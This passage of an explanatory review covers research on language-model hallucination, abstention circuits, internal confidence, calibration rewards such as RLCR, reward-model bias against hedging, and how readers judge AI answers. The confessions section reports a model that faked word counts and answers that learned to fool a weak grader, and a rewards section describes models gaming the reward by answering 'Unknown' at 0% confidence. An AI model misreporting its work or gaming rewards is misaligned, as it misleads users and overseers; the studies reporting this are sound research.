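| Batkin's sport | "Known" features strengthened | Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Known answer" features weakened | Claude sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | "Unknown name" features strengthened | Claude still did not decline |
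| A paper by Batson | "Known answer" features strengthened | Claude invented an answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | "Known" features weakened substantially | Claude eventually declined |

Four of the five results fit the explanation, but strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to change the features by large amounts to get interesting effects, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

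Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases are successes. The method relies on an imperfect imitation of the model, and it doesn't explain how the model moves information from one word to another. The Karpathy answer is a single example. The study is good evidence that this mechanism exists in one model, but we can't tell from it what share of that model's hallucinations the mechanism causes.

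Still, it suggests why a model goes on guessing after post-training, a question the pretraining theory left open. Post-training seems to have given Claude a check on whether a name is familiar, which is easier than checking whether it has the particular fact. Claude usually has the fact when the name is familiar, but not when the fact is an obscure detail about a well-known person. This could explain the invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, since Kalai is a published researcher, but nobody has traced how they were produced.

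### Abstention signals that come late

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues looked for the parts of a network that determine whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They mixed answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer.

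Nguyen and colleagues looked at the scores that a model gives to its possible first tokens. They took the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that would begin an abstention:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

When this margin is above zero, the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched what the models went on to do in 97.6% of cases. The margin was generally lower for unanswerable questions and separated them from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81. Even so, it was at or above zero for 27% of the unanswerable questions, and this share ranged from 11% in Qwen 9B to 41% in Gemma 4B. The models' internal scores therefore contained information about which questions had no answer, but the models did not fully use it.

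The margin is roughly the sum of contributions from many components across the layers. To find the important ones, the researchers gave each component an adjustable gate and tuned the gates together so that the margin rose on answerable questions and fell on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the gates toward open in one run and toward closed in another. They called a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite the push to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite the push to open. Across models, the two groups together made up a median of 5.2% of components.

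The running total moved towards answering over about the first 80% of the layers, even on questions that the model ultimately declined. On those questions, it dropped sharply only after that point.

The researchers tested the two groups of components by amplifying their output. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components by a factor of up to three reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components had the opposite effects. The models answered 41.8% of unanswerable questions and declined 21.0% of answerable ones. At a factor of ten or more, the models almost never declined answerable questions. But the models still answered some unanswerable questions even when the abstention-promoting components were amplified by a factor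 of 1,000.

When the abstention-promoting components were removed, the models answered more often, as expected. Removing the commitment-promoting components should have made them abstain more, but changes from abstaining to answering outnumbered the reverse by 31.7% to 3.4%. This may be partly because the procedure labels components by whether they add more to the margin on answerable or unanswerable questions, not by whether they raise or lower it. A component that lowered the margin only on unanswerable questions would be labeled commitment-promoting, even though it would help the model abstain when it should.

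This can be reconciled with the account from Claude, although the two seem opposed. In Claude, "can't answer" is on at the start and something has to suppress it, but there was also a pathway towards naming a sport, and the outcome depended on which pathway was stronger. Still, the results from the ten models are a reason not to assume that every chatbot abstains by default. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the familiar-name mechanism or study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the question about Karpathy, who has written papers that Claude could have named.

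The paper's most practical result is a small classifier that used the circuit better than the models did. It took each component's contribution separately as input and decided whether to answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the margin alone, and declined only 12.7% of the answerable questions. Adding the contributions into one margin evidently discarded useful information.

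### Confidence that affects abstention but stays hidden

Both studies explain abstention by the balance between competing signals. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked whether one of those signals is the model's confidence in its answer. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, converted to multiple choice with four options.

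In the first round, the models had to choose one of four options. The researchers measured confidence from the probability each model gave its chosen option, adjusted to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. They also showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In the second round, they added a fifth option for abstaining. They had already measured confidence by then, so the choice to abstain could not have influenced it.

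GPT-4o's earlier confidence predicted its abstentions much better than the question's difficulty or its wording and topic did. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence made abstention about 12 points less likely. At 77% confidence, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer. Confidence also predicted abstention in the other three models. The researchers excluded a fifth, Llama 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

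Researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B to test whether this changed how often it abstained. They averaged its activity over 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence, then subtracted the average over 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. Adding this difference to the model's activity on new questions reduced abstention from 28.2% to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%.

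This is strong evidence that the altered signal affects abstention, but weaker evidence that the signal is purely confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the two sets of questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the abstention option, so the difference may also contain a general tendency to abstain. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence between the answers and the abstention option, and 26% to a change in how confidence led to abstention.

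The models' stated confidence ratings correlated with their token-based confidence at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Yet in all four models, each measure improved predictions of abstention when the other was already known. Kumaran and colleagues therefore looked for a common source in Gemma's activity just before it answered. That activity explained 39% of the variation in stated ratings and 58% in token-based confidence. After they accounted for it, neither measure helped much in predicting the other. Each seems to capture only part of a richer internal signal.

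Readers see very little of this signal. According to the researchers' fitted curve, GPT-4o would still answer about 30% of the questions on which its confidence was 60%. The prompt required a bare option number, so those answers looked the same as answers given at 99% confidence. Asking the model to rate its confidence would have recovered part of this information, but the correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 between such ratings and token-based confidence leaves most of the variation in the latter unexplained.

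Abstention was also a poor warning of wrong answers. With the fifth option, GPT-4o got 30.0% of the questions right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on the other 56.6%. It had got 63.7% right in the first round, so withholding the same number of answers at random would have left about 27.6% right and 15.8% wrong. Its token-based confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90, so abstaining whenever that confidence fell below a cut-off should have worked far better. The prompt may have contributed to the poor result, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option when all of them did.

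In Gemma, the activity before the answer only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.59), and token-based confidence did little better (0.62). Even a faithful report of Gemma's confidence would have given readers little warning of a wrong answer.

### Errors made at high internal confidence

A model can also have high internal confidence in a false answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looked for cases where a model can produce the right answer but gives a wrong one with high confidence. The study used Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

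The researchers first selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then put these questions into two new settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, a student named Bob is taking a test, and the prompt contains deliberate spelling mistakes and advice to guess rather than not answer. When the model now gave a wrong answer, they measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers repeatedly. For each measure, they set the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

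Between 10% and 40% of these wrong answers were above the cut-off for certainty. These percentages cover only errors on questions that the model had previously got right, so they don't measure how often users would encounter a high-certainty error. However, the high-certainty errors were not random. For Mistral's instruction-tuned version on TriviaQA, the sets of high-probability errors in the two settings overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% for randomly chosen sets of its errors.

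Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, made the problem worse. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors in the child setting had a probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this change on a larger scale in *The Alignment Paradox*, without requiring that the model be able to produce the right answer. They gave about 22,000 factual questions to five models before and after post-training, and counted wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their counts, show how often answers in that range were wrong.

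| Model | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Wrong among confident answers before | Wrong among confident answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

The number of confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35, partly because the post-trained models gave more answers of every kind at this confidence level, including right ones. Confident errors still made up only roughly 5% to 16% of all wrong answers. The 95% threshold is also less strict than it sounds, because it applies to the geometric mean described earlier. A four-token name passes if its first token has a probability of about 82% and the other three are certain.

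Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in confident errors to changes in the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but their own comparison doesn't clearly support this. In Mistral-7B, they counted 63 confident errors before post-training. After it, they counted 1,630 with the chat format and 864 without it, so the format accounts for about half of the increase. The same calculation gives about two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B.

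Confident errors may arise partly from how direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common post-training method, changes a model's weights. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Widening this gap always improves the training objective a little, so training keeps pushing it wider even when the model has no information about the fact in question. Huang and colleagues capped the gap. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors with the cap and 2,409 without it. After one pass the figures were 1,591 and 1,630, so the cap mainly prevented damage from prolonged training.

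Warnings based on doubt fail for confident errors because the model's signals look much the same as for correct answers. In Mistral-7B, the top token's lead over the next one stayed near zero until about 85% of the way through the layers, then rose steeply. The rise was the same whether the confident answer was right or wrong. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error, 68.4% of the errors came back unchanged.

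On LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, Huang and colleagues tried five remedies that require no retraining. The best one removed 8.3% of the confident errors while keeping 97% of the right answers. Telling the model to express uncertainty removed 5.6% of them but lost about a third of the right answers.

Some internal measures may still detect hallucination. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 measures of uncertainty and found that their link with hallucination was often weak but varied widely between models and kinds of error. An answer that looks certain by its token probabilities may look less certain by another measure. Kim and colleagues tested uncertainty-based methods for detecting confabulations, the errors that persist under every rewording. Methods that read a model's internal activity did best, and methods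 that rely on stated doubt did worst.

Detecting a confabulation does not supply the right answer. In Kim and colleagues' tests, only methods that used outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of the confabulations they detected, about 20%.

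## How the training reward changes a model's stated confidence

A model's internal signs of doubt help users only if they show up in its answers, and training affects whether they do. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They rewarded one copy only for correct answers, while the other copy's reward also depended on the confidence it stated. They asked the original model and both copies who won the Oceanography Society's 2018 Jerlov Award, which went to Annick Bricaud. The original model named Lisa Levin, with 95% confidence. The copy trained only for correctness named Laurence C. Smith, with 100% confidence, and the copy also trained on confidence named David W. Schiedek, with 25% confidence.

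All three names are wrong, but only the one at 25% comes with a reason to check it.

Both copies were trained with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each training question many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, all three names above score 0, whatever confidence the model states. A lucky guess scores as much as a known fact, as it does in the right-or-wrong tests that reward guessing.

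### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues call their alternative RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, analyses what could be wrong with it, and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The term after the minus sign is the squared error that the Brier score averages. A right answer at 100% confidence earns 1 and a wrong one at 100% earns −1. The wrong name at 25% costs the model only about 0.06.

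Now suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right. It earns $1-(1-q)^2$ if it is right and $-q^2$ if it is wrong, so the expected reward is

$$p\,\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr) - (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq - q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The expected reward falls by the square of the gap between the model's stated confidence $q$ and the true chance $p$ that its answer is right. It is therefore highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. If an answer has a 40% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.16 for stating 40% confidence, 0.07 for 70% and −0.20 for 100%. Under the correctness-only reward, the average is 0.40 in all three cases.

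The model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, because $p^2$ rises with $p$. It would be perfectly calibrated if it gave an answer it knew to be wrong and stated 0% confidence, but its reward would be 0.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the RLCR reward is closely related to the error penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. In the equivalent test, an examiner draws a threshold $t$ at random after the model has stated its confidence $q$. If $q$ is above $t$, the examiner marks the answer with the error penalty for that threshold, $L = t/(1-t)$. If $q$ is below $t$, the answer counts as an abstention. When the examiner draws low thresholds more often than high ones, in proportion to $1-t$, the average score is exactly the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore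 trains the model to state a confidence that can be used to decide whether to answer or abstain at any threshold.

Rewarding a model for abstaining trains it only to judge whether its confidence is above a single threshold. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. When they later asked it to answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for a model trained with RLCR.

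### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Their main training set was a modified version of HotpotQA, in which each question requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the 20,000 questions. They tested the trained models on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The last three columns are averages over those six.

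| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model that rates the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

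The results for the model trained only for correctness are what we would expect if it stated nearly 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error equals its error rate, 37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere, and its AUROC is at chance. RLCR produced a usable warning, but its accuracy on HotpotQA was about one percentage point lower.

The comparison slightly favours RLCR, because the correctness-only model was never trained to state its confidence. The researchers had to add a phrase after its answer and have it fill in a confidence number. But lack of prompting explains little of the gap. When they asked the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty first, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was still just 0.09 when they told it to skip the analysis.

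The results also differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions used in earlier experiments, the RLCR model got 12% right with a calibration error of 0.34, which is poor but far better than the correctness-only model's 0.88. On CommonsenseQA, the correctness-only model looked better calibrated, with an error of 0.09 against the RLCR model's 0.30. This was because it stated 85% to 100% confidence on every question and happened to get about 91% right, while the RLCR model stated too little confidence.

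Training on mathematics gave similar results. The correctness-only and RLCR models both solved about 73% of the test problems, but calibration error was 0.26 for the correctness-only model and 0.10 for RLCR. Here the second model that rates answers matched RLCR on calibration and was better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. Outside mathematics, its AUROC fell to 0.55, while RLCR's was 0.60.

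Damani and colleagues also trained the model on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis before the RLCR training on mathematics. This improved calibration further, but accuracy outside mathematics dropped to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone. The model often reasoned to the right answer and then put an arbitrary number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

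The gain also depends on the model. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the calibration error on HotpotQA was still 0.23 after RLCR, compared with 0.36 after correctness-only training.

### Rewards that make giving up pay

RLCR relies on a penalty of limited size. Another common penalty is the log score, which adds $\ln q$ to the reward for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. For any given answer, honesty is still the best policy. But the expected reward for an honest statement is then

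$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is −0.27 when $p$ is 0.4. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving up.

Damani and colleagues derive the general condition: at every stated confidence $q$, the penalty on a right answer minus the penalty on a wrong one must not exceed the reward for being right. With squared error, the difference is $(1-q)^2 - q^2 = 1-2q$, which never exceeds the reward of 1 for a right answer. With the log score, it is $\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$, which grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero, so no fixed reward for being right is large enough.

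A bounded penalty can still be too large. If we double the squared-error penalty, a model that states its confidence honestly earns $p(2p-1)$ on average, where $p$ is its chance of being right. This reward is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%.

Damani and colleagues tested whether models would exploit this by showing a model up to five random draws from five options and having it predict the next one. When trained with the log score, the model nearly always gave an invalid option at 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy. When trained with squared error, it got 34% right and was well calibrated. On HotpotQA, however, training with the log score did not cause this collapse, and accuracy was 59.5%.

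Tan and colleagues did find it on ordinary datasets. They trained three small models with a range of rewards. The table gives the accuracy of one of the models, Qwen 2.5 3B, on four groups of questions. DeepMath is a set of mathematics problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 65.7% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
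| RLCR | 65.0% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| RLCR with the penalty doubled | 65.1% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 64.7% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Squared error alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some of these models ended up replying "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which isn't always a bad outcome. With the doubled penalty, giving up has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the chance of being right is below 50%, and a user might well prefer "Unknown" to an answer from a group that is right 21% of the time. But on DeepMath the model answered "Unknown" to every problem, including easy ones that correctness-only training had taught it to solve more than half the time. Damani and colleagues suggest in their discussion of abstention rewards that this may happen because a model that has learned to abstain on difficult questions may stop attempting them, and then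 can't get better at them.

The RLCR reward had little effect on accuracy in Tan and colleagues' tests. Across ten groups of questions, the change in Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.4 percentage points to a loss of 2.1. Training that rewarded only correctness produced the most overconfident models.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that RLCR reduced accuracy more on harder problems. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. Accuracy was 40.0% with correctness-only training and 32.8% with RLCR, but the set has only 30 problems, so the gap is about two problems. On a set of programming problems, accuracy was 32.0% with correctness-only training and 26.7% with RLCR. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the gap was 0.9 percentage points (57.4% against 56.5%).

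They attribute the drawback to a conflict during training. A model tends to be more confident in its right answers, so each step that makes those answers more likely also tends to raise its confidence. If the model is already overconfident, a step towards better calibration has to lower its confidence. This doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' proof, which describes the best possible end point, not how training reaches it.

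Ma and colleagues solve this by splitting the reward, so that the correctness reward applies only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward applies only to the stated confidence. They also compare the stated confidence with a mixture of whether this attempt was right and how many of eight attempts at the same question were right. Average accuracy rose to 60.8%, about what correctness-only training achieved when the researchers took confidence from token probabilities instead of asking the model for it. The calibration error was 0.128, slightly better than RLCR's 0.139.

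Tan and colleagues object that this penalty doesn't necessarily reward honesty, because it uses the absolute error instead of the squared error. If the stated confidence had to match only the result of a single attempt, the model would minimize its expected penalty by stating 0% for an answer with a 40% chance of being right. Including the success rate over eight attempts reduces this problem.

### What ordinary post-training does to confidence

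These calibration rewards are research methods. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included an early chart of how ordinary post-training affects calibration. The model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy reasonably well before post-training and less well afterwards. Developers have mostly not published such charts since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, for calibration results and found none.

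*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared models before and after post-training, using multiple-choice questions and six pairs from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but also raised the calibration error of the token probabilities from 0.06 to 0.19. Putting the questions in chat format raised the error further, to 0.22. The format therefore mattered less here than for the confident errors that Huang and colleagues counted.

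The models' stated confidence was also less well calibrated after post-training. The researchers asked each model to give its confidence in each of the four options in turn, as a percentage. The average calibration error was 0.39 before post-training and 0.61 for the post-trained models in chat format. A model that stated 100% for every option would score 0.75.

These pairs can't show which part of post-training causes the damage, because developers combine several methods. Ma and colleagues isolated one method by training Qwen3-8B further for correctness alone. The model's confidence on AIME 2024, measured from token probabilities, rose from an average of about 0.88 to above 0.98 and varied much less from answer to answer.

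The results for stated confidence show that a falling calibration error can be misleading. Across the five mathematics tests, the error fell from 0.435 to 0.372 after correctness-only training because accuracy rose by 11 percentage points while confidence stayed just as high. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, fell from 0.61 to 0.53, barely above chance.

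To see why a reward for correctness pushes probabilities towards certainty, consider a model that has to judge whether an answer is correct, in a situation where 70% of such answers are. In supervised training, the model sees the correct verdicts and receives a penalty based on the log of the probability it gave to each one. Its average penalty is lowest when it gives "yes" a probability of 70%. Now suppose it earns 1 point for each correct verdict instead. If it replies "yes" with probability $q$, its expected reward is

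$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

which is highest when $q$ is 1. Even a small majority is enough to push the model towards certainty. The log penalty is safe in the supervised case because the data fix what the model has to predict, so it can't improve its score by choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared the two kinds of training directly. They trained Qwen3-4B further on the same data in three ways: supervised training, reinforcement learning with the common algorithm GRPO, and DPO, the preference method described earlier. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the possible labels or, for open questions, from the probability that the model gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. The figures are averages over seven tasks.

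| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but these averages only partly support that. Calibration error fell with both methods, which the researchers attribute to higher accuracy. AUROC stayed level with GRPO and fell slightly with DPO. The model had also been through reinforcement learning before the experiment began, and that training may already have done much of the damage. The results better support the conclusion that supervised training can repair a model's confidence, at least on the kinds of task it trains on.

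The repair made the model's confidence more useful for deciding when to look up documents. Xie and colleagues had the model do so whenever its confidence in a trivia answer was below a cut-off. With the original model, raising the cut-off from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions looked up from only 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0% or 100%. After supervised training, the same change in cut-off increased the share from 2% to 84%. With a cut-off of 70%, the model looked up 58% of the questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain it would have got from looking up all of them.

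### Reward models that penalise doubt

A correctness-only reward ignores the model's stated confidence, but preference training can directly penalise expressions of doubt. In the usual version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, the chatbot learns not to hedge, even when it is unsure.

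*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested two reward models with pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Without stated confidence, both models usually scored the preferred answer higher. When identical answers were given different confidence levels, both models scored the more confident version higher, whether the answer was preferred or rejected. The models became much worse at telling preferred answers from rejected ones when the rejected answer carried high confidence and the preferred one low confidence.

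In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model scored plain statements higher than statements that expressed certainty or doubt. The average scores were 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for expressions of certainty, and −1.86 for expressions of doubt. Confident hallucinations also usually take the form of plain statements.

The bias seems to start with the people who compare the answers. In the answers that human raters had chosen, the same researchers found a bias against expressions of doubt but no preference for expressions of certainty. Models trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while base models and models with only instruction tuning used more expressions of doubt.

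A rater may have good reason to prefer a correct answer without a hedge, since the reader doesn't need one. This preference becomes a problem when the reward model also favours unhedged answers that are wrong. RLCR avoids this by checking whether each answer is correct before rewarding or penalising the stated confidence, but that requires questions with known answers. Other researchers train a model's hedges to match its internal confidence, which a later section covers.

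### More confidence in its own answers

Post-trained models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. A chat program sends the model a transcript that labels each passage as coming from the user or the assistant (the model). Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense placed the same answer under each label and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. On average, the six post-trained models stated a percentage 18 points higher when the answer was labeled as the assistant's. The difference was 27 points when the models instead chose from seven ratings between "very low" and "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 11 and 22 points.

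Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in all four should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the average total was between about 198% and 315% when the answers were labeled as the assistant's, and between 135% and 243% when they were labeled as the user's. Labeling the answers as the user's reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

Language models tend to agree with users, so we might have expected the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence for it, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The researchers presented each of the four options as the assistant's answer, so the model would not have chosen most of its "own" answers. One prompt also said "your answer" while the other said "the answer". However, they found the same pattern on mathematics problems and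 on questions without listed options.

Developers can use this result without retraining the model. Before requesting a confidence score, their software can present the model's answer as if the user had written it. This improved calibration in nearly every test, although the amount varied widely between models.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty separately from the answer. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method for training models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-5 Thinking to produce such a report about its latest response when asked.

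Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the main answer. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI researchers who compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in and collect a reward while keeping what it gained by misbehaving. Under RLCR, by contrast, a model that gives a wrong answer always loses the point for correctness, however honest it is about its confidence.

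The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* describes a model that had to write sentences of set lengths. It added numbers such as "(12)" and "(18)" as if it had counted the words, but the numbers were wrong. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the required counts. In OpenAI's stress tests, the model broke a rule and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time. During training, confessions became more accurate even as the main answers got better at fooling a weak grader.

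The 4.4% figure is for broken rules, so it is weak evidence about false facts. In the word-count case, the model could compare its own sentences with the instruction. When it gives a false name with high internal confidence, it may have no sign that anything is wrong. Winsome Marketing, a marketing blog that summarised the work, reports that missed confessions came mostly from real confusion, including ambiguous instructions and mistakes the model had not recognised. Confession training may therefore help with guesses a model can recognise as guesses, but it is likely to miss hallucinations the model has no internal reason to doubt.

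## What readers do with confident and hedged answers

In the Jerlov Award example, the model trained on calibration gave a wrong name with 25% confidence. That figure helps readers only if they treat the name differently from one given at 95%. Most chatbot answers include no such figure, so people must judge them by their wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. When *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the results, UC Irvine (2025) quoted Steyvers describing a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

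### How much readers believe

In the experiments, 301 people in the United States each judged answers to 40 questions. In the first experiment, 122 of them saw each question with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Two groups saw multiple-choice exam questions, answered by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. A third group saw trivia questions, answered by a small version of GPT-4o.

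Participants did not see the models' internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. The researchers picked questions across the whole range of internal confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly, leaving participants many errors to notice.

| Model | Questions | AUROC of internal confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
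| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence was also less well calibrated than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because they trusted the answers too much. Readers who thought they knew a subject were not clearly better at judging answers about it. With GPT-3.5, their AUROC was 0.60, against 0.58 for other readers, a difference that could be due to chance, and both groups had a calibration error of 0.29.

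The comparison seems fair even though most participants knew too little to answer the questions themselves, because people often ask chatbots about things they don't know and then have only the explanation to judge the answer by. These explanations conveyed very little of the doubt in the models' token probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, neither of which they tested. Preference training may favour long, detailed explanations because people like them. A model may also write whatever best supports the answer it has already given.

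In the second experiment, with another 179 people, the researchers varied how sure the model said it was ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and whether it gave a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, these responses were typically 115, 34 and 9 words long.

Readers' confidence rose with each step toward more confident wording, so they did notice the hedges. Longer explanations also raised their confidence but did not help them spot errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people, explanations likewise made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

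The wording in the second experiment did not depend on the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of hedges that reflect that confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses where the wording matched it, such as "not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. In this subset, readers' calibration and discrimination improved for all three models. This is a simulation, because no participant used a chatbot whose hedges consistently matched its confidence. Someone who did might learn to take the hedges more seriously.

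Honest wording improved participants' judgement of the model's answers, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose an answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell when an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to choose a better one.

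### Hedges that send readers to check

A hedge can help readers more when they can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), researchers gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resource they wanted. One group had no AI. The others saw AI answers, half of them wrong, based on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. For two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me...") or in general terms ("There is uncertainty, but it seems like...").

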